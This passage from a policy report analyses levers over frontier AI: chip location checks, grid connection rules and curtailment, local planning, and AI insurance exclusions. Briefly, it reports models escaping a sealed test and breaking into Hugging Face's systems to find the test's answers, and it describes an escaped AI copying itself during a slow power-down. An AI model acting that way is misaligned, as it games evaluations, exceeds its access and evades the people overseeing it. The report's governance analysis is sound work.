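Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away an accelerator could be. A trusted server sends the accelerator a random number, and the accelerator signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most 500 kilometres away. An accelerator in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. But a 5-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore could also come from much of Malaysia, and a slow reply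 doesn't show that the accelerator is far away, because networks are often slow. The accelerator's designer has to provide the protected key and suitable software.

A licensing feature would make the accelerator stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital permit. This could affect severe risk more directly, since a government could withhold permits from a developer that skipped a safety test. It would also attract hackers, who might use it to switch off a hospital's computers. Again, the designer would build the feature into the processor.

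Packaging can help protect the secret key used in the location check. Anyone who extracts the key can answer the check from a computer in Singapore while the accelerator runs in China. A designer such as Nvidia could make extraction harder by sealing a separate security chip inside the package, or by surrounding the package with a fine mesh that destroys the key when someone cuts it. The packaging firm would have to fit the security chip, and either it or the server maker could fit the mesh. The packaging firm would follow the designer's orders, so a government that wanted these features would need to persuade or oblige the designer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises such policies for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it. This criticism applies strongly to seals that must withstand an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

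Counting dies would need no new technology. Foundries already send BIS quarterly reports on the chips they make for authorised designers. BIS gave foundries this job because only a few can make such chips, while there are more designers and packaging firms. If approved packaging firms also reported how many dies they had packaged for each designer, BIS could compare the two totals. Faulty dies and unsold stock would explain small differences. But both sets of reports would have to cover every designer. The current foundry reports would have missed the Huawei case, because Sophgo is headquartered in China and so could not have been an authorised designer. With wider reporting, BIS would have seen about two million dies and, if no approved firm had packaged them, would have had good reason to ask where they went.

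## Regulatory proceedings: electricity utilities and local planning bodies

A frontier data centre can need hundreds of megawatts, and an electricity utility can make it wait years for a connection. But the utility can't easily refuse a data centre because of what the AI models there might do, since US law requires utilities to treat similar customers alike. Local planning bodies have more freedom to refuse, and they have rejected data centres, mostly over electricity bills, water and noise.

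### How a data centre gets power

Several organisations share the decision. The table shows roughly how they share it in the area run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Most of the table follows *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales.

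| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer asks for a number of megawatts at a particular site | The utility that owns the local lines |
| Grid study | Engineers work out whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load | The utility and PJM, under rules that FERC oversees |
| Upgrades | The utility builds the equipment that the study found necessary | The utility for local lines, PJM for regional ones; FERC oversees how customers share the cost |
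| Contract and tariff | The customer accepts a price, a minimum payment and any terms for curtailment | Usually the state utility commission |
| Site | The developer gets permission to build | A local planning body, sometimes with a state agency |

A tariff here is a published schedule of prices and conditions, not a tax on imports.

Nobody publishes a good current figure for how long data centres wait to connect to the grid. The best-known figure is a maximum from 2024, when the utility Dominion warned that new connections in Northern Virginia could take up to seven years, according to comments the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, filed with FERC. In Texas, which has its own grid, regulators decided in June 2026 to study large connection requests in batches. The law firm Linklaters reports that applications for the second batch should open in summer 2027, so a developer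 that missed the first may have to wait about a year just to apply.

In February 2026 Dominion had a queue of requests for about 70 gigawatts (70,000 megawatts), nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served, and in May American Electric Power reported about 190 gigawatts, according to a paper by the Institute for Progress. These figures greatly overstate the number of delayed projects, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. American Electric Power's Ohio subsidiary stopped signing up new data centres in 2023. In 2025 it adopted a tariff that makes them pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. If Dominion's queue shrank by the same proportion, it would still hold about 30 gigawatts, more than the utility's record demand.

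### What the federal orders are about

FERC has issued a series of orders on data centres since late 2025. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centres built beside a power station and connected directly to it. Such a data centre might use 500 megawatts but take only 100 from the grid, and PJM's tariff did not make clear what it should pay. FERC told PJM to offer a service with a guaranteed maximum draw, a cheaper service that PJM could interrupt, and a temporary interruptible service for customers waiting for upgrades. *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* (Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these was final by June 2026.

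In January 2026 FERC approved rules from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The rules cover new loads of at least 50 megawatts on high-voltage lines and at least 10 megawatts on lower-voltage ones. As FERC describes them, these customers need extra studies and must send live data on their electricity use. They can't normally change that use by more than 20 megawatts a minute, and the operator of the lines must be able to disconnect them remotely. In June FERC let SPP add an interruptible service that customers can use for up to seven years while they wait for permanent service.

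FERC took the broadest action on June 18, 2026, when it ordered PJM, SPP and the four other regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their tariffs. These regions serve nearly two thirds of US electricity load, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 megawatts and finishing each large load's grid study in 60 to 90 days. Large customers would also sign agreements to pay for upgrades, so that households don't have to pay for them if a data centre never opens. Wilson and Li expect shorter queues eventually but little immediate effect.

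The grid operators had 60 days to reply, and FERC offered to consider extensions of up to 90 days. Most seem to have used the extensions, since they filed their proposals on November 16, about 150 days after the orders. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed studying new loads and new power stations together in a single one-year review. That is much slower than FERC's target, though the review covers more. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five of the six operators had submitted reforms by November 19.

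All these orders concern speed, cost and reliability. FERC has good reason to worry about all three, since PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those coming from data centres. In announcing the June orders, FERC wrote of "speed to power" and of leading the global race on AI, which shows that it was paying close attention to AI as a business and as a contest between nations.

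### Severe risk in the dockets

FERC's docket on large loads (RM26-4), the public file of the proceeding, drew more than 3,500 pages of comments from utilities, data centre developers, power producers and state regulators, according to CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*. A commenter may have raised loss of control over AI, but FERC does not mention it in its fact sheet on the resulting orders.

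The commenters had other concerns. The Solar Energy Industries Association (2025) opened its comments by saying that the country needs electricity for a race for "global dominance" in AI. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) feared that data centre developers would seek out places with the weakest rules, and asked FERC to make developers pay the full cost of their connections.

The Institute for Progress came closest to raising a severe risk. It wants data centres built faster, but it also asked FERC for mandatory security rules. A data centre can drop or add a gigawatt in a fraction of a second, whereas an aluminium smelter changes its power use slowly. An attacker who took over the software that manages a data centre's power could destabilise the grid by repeatedly switching the load on and off. In its later paper, the Institute argued that AI had made this more urgent, citing Claude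 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that completed a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Its solution was to offer data centres a faster connection to the grid if they accept interruptions and secure the systems that communicate with it. They would have to separate those systems from the computers running AI, control remote access and have an outside party check the work. None of the five categories of reform in FERC's June orders covers cyber security. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, is preparing binding rules for data centres but left security out of the first set. The Institute for Progress doesn't expect the rules to take effect before 2028.

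An attack on the power grid is a severe risk, and FERC has clear authority over the grid's reliability, so this proposal was more likely to be considered than most arguments about AI safety would be. It would protect the grid from someone who breaks into a data centre, but it would not require anyone to check whether a model trained there was dangerous.

### Using the connection to learn what a site is for

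Some people who work on AI safety want to go further and use power connections to govern frontier AI itself. They don't expect utility engineers to judge models. The idea has four parts:

1. **Disclosure.** A very large computing site would state whether it will train or run frontier models, who its main customers are and what backup power it has.
2. **Verification.** An AI safety or cyber security agency would check those statements.
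3. **Conditional access.** The site would get its connection, or a faster one, only if it passed.
4. **Emergency curtailment.** In a crisis, a designated authority could order the utility to cut the site's power.

Utilities already rely on other people's judgement in a similar way when they wait for an electrical inspector to approve a building before switching on its power.

Disclosure is the easiest part to defend, partly because large customers are already conspicuous. FERC's suggested threshold of 50 megawatts also happens to be about right. The 32,500 H100 chips that could reach SB 53's frontier level in 90 days would draw about 45 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the servers, network and cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same training run would now fit on a smaller site. Many factories and ordinary cloud data centres also use more than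 50 megawatts, so someone would have to ask which large customers are frontier developers.

Québec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, already asks some customers what their computers are for. It has a separate tariff for businesses that use at least 50 kilowatts for cryptocurrency and similar blockchain computing. A customer that gave another purpose when it applied can face different connection costs if Hydro-Québec finds it doing this work within five years. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose whether they have a similar request elsewhere in the state and what backup generation they have. These rules were meant to help manage the grid and its costs, but they show that a utility can ask customers for more than how much power they need.

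Frontier AI would be harder to classify than cryptocurrency mining, because a mine does one job for years. A cloud data centre might run a hospital's records one month and train a frontier model the next, and its owner may not know which it is doing. The answer on the application form would soon be out of date. A cloud company's report on how much computing a customer has rented would be more precise, so power disclosures would mainly be useful for finding sites where a developer owns its chips and has no cloud company to report on it.

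NERC's planned register may be the most convenient place to ask about frontier training. Under the criteria NERC proposed in April 2026, the register would include sites with a load of at least 20 megawatts, of which at least 1 megawatt is computing. The question would add only a line or two to the form, but NERC's authority covers reliability, so Congress or another agency would probably have to ask it.

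### Making power conditional on safety

Making the connection depend on the answer is much harder, because utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their area. Federal law also forbids rates and terms of transmission that are "unduly discriminatory". The word "unduly" allows some differences in treatment, and FERC let SPP treat large loads differently because they affect the grid differently. But a dangerous model and a harmless one can have the same effect on a substation, so a utility that delayed only the dangerous one would have trouble defending that decision.

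A FERC ruling on October 9, 2026 shows how little room the law leaves. PJM wanted to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan because the curtailment rule intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). If PJM couldn't get approval for a rule meant to protect the grid's own supply, a rule about the behaviour of AI models would surely fail without a new law. FERC says it is "a creature of statute", with authority only over what Congress has assigned to it.

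A legislature can relax the duty to serve. Québec did so in 2023 by requiring a minister to authorise new connections of 5 megawatts or more, based partly on the project's economic and environmental effects. A similar law could require frontier training sites to obtain a certificate from an AI safety agency. If one US state did this alone, developers could choose a state without such a law, which is the problem that worried the House Democrats.

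Developers can also generate their own power. When xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis in 2024, the local utility could supply only a small part of what it needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, a workaround that took only a few months. It began training that summer, but the regional power authority did not approve its request for 150 megawatts until November.

The Institute for Progress points out that a site off the grid must build spare generators and its own small network, and gas turbines have been in short supply. Turbines also need air pollution permits, so a developer that avoids the utility still has to deal with an environmental regulator. This was little obstacle at first in Memphis, where training began about a year before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of the turbines in July 2025. To make private generation easier, the Cato Institute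 (2025) asked FERC to support private utilities that would serve data centres separately from the public grid. If many sites generated their own power, safety conditions on grid connections would mostly affect the developers that had stayed on the grid.

Utilities would be reluctant to turn away data centres. Regulators usually let them earn a return on the money they invest, so a new data centre that needs substations and power lines tends to raise their profits. Briefing a utility's managers about severe risk would mean asking them to refuse some of their best customers for a reason their regulator may not accept. It would be better to brief the legislature, which could change the rules.

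### Cutting the power in an emergency

Grid operators already cut large customers' power, or arrange in advance to do so, and computing sites can tolerate these cuts. Hydro-Québec can require its blockchain customers to reduce their demand to 5% of their recent peak, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A site that otherwise ran at full power would lose about 3.3% of its electricity over the year. If all 300 hours fell within a 90-day training run, the run would lose about 12 days.

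Google has signed agreements with several US utilities to cut its data centres' electricity use by up to 1 gigawatt in total when supply is short. Some of these agreements cover machine learning work, which Google can often postpone or move. A training run can save its progress, stop and resume later, so it is easier to interrupt than a hospital's records system.

The Texas law makes curtailment compulsory. Large sites that connect after 2025 must be able to reduce their use when the grid operator is ordering blackouts. The operator can also tell sites with enough backup generation to switch to it. This relieves the grid as much as turning the site off would, but it does nothing for AI safety because the computers keep running on the site's own generators.

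A safety shutdown would therefore have to cut the backup power as well, which the utility doesn't control. It would also need to stop dangerous work without stopping everything else in the building. A cloud data centre may serve emergency services and banks alongside an AI developer, and a utility can cut power only to whole buildings or circuits. The people inside could instead shut down particular servers.

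Speed is another difficulty. A sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand is one of the events grid engineers fear most. At SPP's normal limit of 20 megawatts a minute, a 1,000-megawatt site would take 50 minutes to power down. The operator can order a faster shutdown, but at some risk to other customers' electricity supply. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control might use those 50 minutes to copy itself elsewhere. If it already had copies in other data centres, cutting the power to one site would not stop it.

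Curtailment would be more useful against an unfinished training run, because the model would exist in only a few places. It might also help if a developer refused a lawful order to stop. In most other cases, a government that could identify the right building could instead order the developer or cloud company to shut down the servers.

Officials could also abuse the authority to cut off an AI company's electricity, using it against a company they disliked or to help a competitor. The Commerce Department's unexplained controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 show that this worry is realistic. Supporters of emergency curtailment suggest written triggers, a time limit, a record of every use and a review afterwards. Requiring a court order would be a stronger protection, and the order would often come soon enough because most training runs last for weeks. The safeguards would be hardest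 to maintain in a sudden emergency, when the authority would be most useful.

Of the four parts, disclosure seems worth pursuing now, because it takes little effort and does little harm if it proves useless. Governments could also find out in advance which very large sites can run without the grid, and for how long. The case for a special power to cut off a site's electricity is weaker until someone shows what it adds to an order to shut down the servers.

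### Local planning bodies

A county board or city council that controls land use can reject a data centre at a single meeting. It often has wide discretion over rezoning, and its members answer to voters who live near the site. Unlike a utility, it usually gains nothing when a data centre buys more power, though it may want the tax revenue.

Planning bodies have used this discretion often. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of US projects blocked or delayed by opposition between late March and June 2025. Its first report, which covered a longer period, counted $64 billion. These totals use the developers' announced values and combine refusals with delays, which account for most of the money. Using a stricter measure, the news outlet Heatmap found at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled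 projects would have used about 4.7 gigawatts. PJM alone expects data centres to add 30 gigawatts by 2030, so local opposition has removed only a small part of the planned growth.

Some places have temporarily stopped considering applications for data centres. New Orleans and Madison, Wisconsin, each adopted a one-year moratorium in January 2026 to give officials time to write rules. In April, Maine's legislature voted to pause data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill.

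It is hard to say how many of these projects ended and how many moved, because a developer rarely announces that a new site replaces an old one. Individual cases suggest that large companies can usually adapt:

- In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre that residents feared would use too much water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, switched to a cooling system that needs much less water, and won approval for its power contract from the state commission that December.
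- Microsoft withdrew a plan for Caledonia, Wisconsin in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. It was already building a large data centre a few miles away in Mount Pleasant, where the village approved a major expansion a few months later.
- Google withdrew a $1 billion proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before a council vote it seemed likely to lose. It continued to build data centres elsewhere, including in Indiana.

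A company can thus still build elsewhere after a final refusal at one site. The refusal probably delays a frontier model even less than it delays the company, since the biggest developers plan several sites at once. Local refusals would matter more if enough places refused at the same time, or if a developer had committed its chips to one site and had nowhere else to put them.

Local planning decisions have also had little to do with severe risk. A planning body considers traffic, noise, water and the look of the building, and its legal authority usually covers little else. A board that rejected a data centre because of what its models might do would invite a lawsuit, and a judge might well doubt that the same model would be any safer in the next county. Residents sometimes raise fears about AI at hearings, but even a board that shares those fears has good reason to base a refusal on an issue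 within its authority, such as the water supply.

Local opposition slows construction, but supporting it is an unreliable way to reduce severe risk. The delays fall on whichever company chose an unpopular site, however careful that company is, and they end when the developer installs quieter cooling fans or moves to a more receptive county. Companies also learn which places to avoid. Safety advocates who join a campaign about water without caring about water may lose the trust of both residents and legislators.

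In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would stop construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed protections, including some for the safety of AI itself. Developers could not avoid a national pause by moving to the next county, but they could still build abroad or train on chips already installed. The bill would also need a majority in Congress, and that majority could probably regulate frontier developers directly.

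## Policy filings and company disclosures: insurers

Unlike a utility, an insurer can usually refuse a customer for almost any commercial reason, including fear of what the customer's AI might do. But a developer can manage without a policy, so the insurer's leverage depends on how much the developer wants one. In 2026 American insurers were mostly concerned with the much larger group of ordinary businesses that use AI, and they asked regulators to let them exclude AI losses from those businesses' policies.

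### How an exclusion gets into a policy

Most American businesses of any size buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when an outsider sues them over an injury, damaged property or certain other harms. Much of the wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for insurers. An exclusion usually goes through these steps:

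1. ISO or an insurer writes an endorsement, a page that changes the standard policy.
2. The insurer files it with the insurance regulator of each state where it wants to use it. Some states must approve the wording first, while others let the insurer start using it and object later.
3. An underwriter decides whether to attach it to a particular customer's policy, usually at the yearly renewal.
4. If the insurer later cites the exclusion to refuse a claim, a court may have to decide what it means.

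State regulators mainly check whether policy wording is lawful, clear and fair to customers, and do not judge AI models. Insurers in the "surplus lines" market, which covers unusual risks, generally don't have to file their policy forms, so the filings leave out part of the market.

In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The descriptions below follow Verisk's, as reported by Insurance Journal, and the examples are hypothetical.

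| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI | Example of a claim it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A machine running AI-written code injures a visitor |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A company's chatbot defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate coverage for products and completed work | A heater designed with generative AI catches fire after sale |

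A business with CG 40 48 would lose cover for the chatbot claim but keep it for the injured visitor's claim. The forms define generative AI as a learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*), and every frontier model meets that definition.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* reports that the exclusion's definition of AI also includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations. The exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a business could lose its cover if a claimant wrongly blamed AI.

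### Permission to exclude

More than 60 property and casualty insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The two figures can't be multiplied to find how many insurers have permission, because the second is a share of requests and a single insurance group can make many.

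Approval allows an insurer to use an AI exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG obtained approval and has said it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the same publication that she expected rapid adoption. She also said that a broad exclusion could make a policy harder to sell and that some insurers might charge extra for AI instead. Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate at renewal to remove or narrow exclusions, and notes that courts read exclusions narrowly.

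CSIS calls these developments a retreat. The filings are better evidence that insurers want the option to exclude AI risks than that they have used it, and nobody has published a count of exclusions in the policies businesses hold.

CSIS's other main evidence is a grid, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. The grid marks 90 of the 112 combinations as "excluded". Many of those exclusions probably have little to do with AI. For example, a policy for claims by employees would never have paid for a patent dispute. Ordinary policies still covered some AI risks, including bodily injury caused by a faulty AI product.

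For now, many businesses have what the industry calls "silent" AI cover, meaning their policies cover some AI losses because they don't mention AI. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, estimated with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if insurers and their customers worry about silent cover.

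### The developers' own cover

The best-known figure for a frontier developer's insurance is disputed. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from Aon. Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper the amount was much lower. Everyone it spoke to agreed the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits OpenAI was facing. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity (money they are willing to put at risk) for companies that provide models.

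Anthropic has already had a loss several times that size, when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. CSIS says the money came from the company's own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully cover the settlement, which leaves open whether insurers paid part of it.

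Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, when it applied to sell shares to the public. In a passage quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns of a catastrophic incident that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover. It also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a lack of expertise as another reason insurers might not cover such an incident.

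The passage is consistent with what Kalinich said from the insurers' side, but it is not a forecast. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly because shareholders who were warned have a weaker case if they sue later. The passage also does not show how much insurance Anthropic has.

### Specialist policies and AIUC-1

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes many start-ups filling the gaps in coverage that exclusions leave. Trout now works for AIUC but did the research before joining.

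The coverage limits are small for frontier developers. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Anthropic would have needed 30 of AIUC's largest policies to pay its copyright settlement, assuming they covered it. SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage is 20 times AIUC's limit and more than three times the cover OpenAI was said to have.

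Specialist insurers look more closely at AI than a general insurer would. Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re has to test the system or examine its record to set a price. Underwriters at Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, ask customers how they govern AI before offering cover. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, pays when somebody sues a business over its use of generative AI.

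AIUC has gone furthest by publishing its own standard, AIUC-1, for companies that sell AI agents. The standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To be certified, a company must show an outside auditor its policies and controls. Testers also try to make the agent misbehave, for example by tricking it into leaking data, and repeat the tests during the year. AIUC can use the results to decide whether to insure the agent and at what price.

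The "society" part of AIUC-1 includes requirements to prevent agents from helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is the clearest sign that an insurer has included severe risk in its own checks. But the standard applies to finished agents that businesses want to sell. AIUC's named customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and a certificate for a voice agent provides little information about how the developer trained the underlying model or what that developer's most capable unreleased model can do.

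### Is generative AI insurable?

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982.

| Group | Criterion | What the insurer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness | Do losses happen by chance, outside the customer's control? |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst single event? |
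| Actuarial | Average loss | Is a typical claim of a known and manageable size? |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Do losses happen often enough to estimate their rate? |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Can the insurer find out what the customer knows about the risk? |
| Market | Premiums | Is there a price that covers the losses and that customers will pay? |
| Market | Coverage limits | Is there a limit that both sides find acceptable? |
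| Societal | Public policy | Would the cover conflict with society's values? |
| Societal | Legality | Does the law allow it? |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applies the criteria to generative AI. CSIS reports the paper's result in two incompatible ways. In its list of key judgments, CSIS says generative AI fails on maximum loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, with the other six criteria at risk. In its detailed discussion, it lists average loss instead of loss frequency among the three failures, and says five of the other criteria are under strain and one poses little difficulty.

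The Geneva Association's summary supports the detailed version. It lists maximum possible losses, average losses and information asymmetries as the most prominent problems.

Maximum loss is a problem because thousands of businesses use the same few models. If one model starts giving the same bad medical advice everywhere, an insurer could receive claims from a large share of its customers at once. Suppose it has sold 1,000 policies with $25 million limits. It can easily pay claims from a few customers a year, but a single faulty model could in principle cost it $25 billion.

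Average loss is hard to estimate because there have been few claims and their sizes vary widely. CSIS illustrates this with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. It wrongly attributes all of them to AI systems confidently generating false content. Anthropic's loss arose from how it obtained books, and another of the losses, $25 million at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud by people using a deepfake. An insurer that separated these kinds of claim would face less uncertainty than CSIS suggests, though still a lot. The Actuary's *Insights* points out that little historical data exists.

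A customer knows which models it uses and how carefully it uses them, but the insurer mostly doesn't. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, the most willing buyers were heavy users of generative AI and companies that had already had a serious incident, according to Carrier Management (2025). If the insurer charged everyone the same, it would attract too many of these customers and lose money.

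Jia and colleagues assessed the risks of businesses that use AI. Severe AI risk would do worse on the same criteria, because there is no record of past losses of control from which to estimate a frequency, and the maximum loss could exceed insurers' total assets. Better data on chatbot errors would help with ordinary AI policies but do little to make a catastrophe insurable.

### What insurers pay attention to

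Insurers are attentive to AI in the everyday sense. The boards of firms that manage Lloyd's syndicates rate AI as their second biggest risk, after geopolitics, according to CSIS. Insurers also recognize that their knowledge of AI is limited. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the market found that most of their answers rested on opinion rather than data.

Insurers are mainly watching lawsuits. The insurance press often repeats Testudo's finding that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This growth is from a very low base, and Testudo sells insurance against such lawsuits. Insurance Journal lists patents, copyright and personal injuries such as privacy violations among the common subjects, all of which are ordinary harms.

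Insurers' other major worry is correlated losses. Kalinich told the Financial Times that they could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This is a concern about financial catastrophe. Bad hiring software at ten thousand businesses would be a disaster for insurers without being a severe risk in the sense used here. A terrorist attack planned with a model's help would be such a risk, but it might produce few claims on AI insurance policies.

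Insurers come closest to severe risk through cyber insurance. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which can find software vulnerabilities much faster than people can. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained that restrictions like this leave underwriters unable to judge what frontier models can do. Underwriters who price policies against hacking have a commercial reason to want to know about dangerous abilities, and that information could also be relevant to attacks on critical systems.

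In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The escape is the important fact for anyone worried about severe risk. A review of the incident, written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their insurance policies define "user", since a policy that covers only people might not pay for what a rogue agent does. Verisk confirmed on July 10, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, that it was drafting new ISO exclusions for AI agents, although CSIS presents them as the market's reaction to such events.

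*Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a cyber insurance executive at Liberty used those words about the catastrophe language in Anthropic's share filing. In the insurance press, Lucas (2026) predicted in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity* that people would cite the filing's phrase about existential risks in litigation. A comment to a trade magazine is weak evidence that insurers are paying attention, and none of the ISO exclusions refers to a model's dangerous abilities.

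Policy limits give an insurer little reason to ask about catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss and a 0.01% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. The expected loss to everyone is $500,000 a year from the smaller event and $5 million from the catastrophe. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays $50 million in either case, so its expected cost is $500,000 a year from the smaller event and only $5,000 from the catastrophe. The catastrophe makes up 91% of the expected harm but 1% of the insurer's expected cost, so an underwriter doing the job well would not spend most of the inspection on it.

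Insurers are therefore inattentive, in the sense used here, to most severe risk, and briefing them would not change their financial incentives. AIUC is a partial exception. Its standard covers weapons even though the limit on its policies gives it little financial reason to do so, perhaps because some of its founders came from AI safety.

### Can a rich developer ignore its insurers?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The copyright settlement would take about 1% of that sum, and a policy as large as OpenAI's reported cover would add about 0.2% to it. Such a company may find insurance convenient but doesn't need it enough to accept an unwelcome safety condition.

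Not all of Anthropic's money is available to pay legal judgments, because the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Several uninsured judgments of $10 billion each would begin to reduce what it could spend on chips. A lack of insurance would strain a smaller developer with $500 million in the bank much sooner. A catastrophe that did more damage than a developer could pay for would bankrupt it with or without a $300 million policy.

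Developers can also quickly work around outside insurers by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered this. Because the parent funds it, a captive adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance. The parent also doesn't have to satisfy an independent underwriter about its safety work. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their risks.

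Pressure could come indirectly, through people who insist that the developer have insurance. Directors don't like to serve without insurance against lawsuits, and Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this coverage. Business customers often require proof of insurance from suppliers. But OpenAI's standard contract caps what customers can recover for most harms at the fees they paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's terms are similar. CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few companies sell frontier models.

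*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) argues that exclusions could still make AI safer. If businesses can't insure their use of AI, they will want systems that are less likely to get them sued, and developers will have to supply them. CSIS worries that the same businesses will use less AI instead. Either response would affect developers' sales, which matter to them much more than their own insurance policies.

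The exclusions are too blunt to do this well. CG 40 47 excludes losses from a thoroughly tested model and a carelessly tested one alike, so a developer gains nothing under it by testing. The safeguards Riedenstein describes, such as human control over important decisions, records of what a system did and bias tests, are meant for ordinary harms. A customer who fears a lawsuit over a hiring tool won't ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

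Verisk's new forms for AI agents may offer a better opportunity. So many insurers use ISO's wording that its small group of drafters is a hub in Farrell and Newman's sense, though insurers can write their own forms, as Berkley did. The drafters could add an exception restoring cover for agents that pass an outside test, which would give developers a reason to have their agents tested. Insurers would probably agree if passing the test predicted fewer claims, as it might for a test of reliability. They would have less reason to include a test of whether agents help people make biological weapons, so someone would have to persuade them to add it for the public's benefit, or a legislature would have to require it.

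## Economic models and historical cases: whether insurance reduces harm

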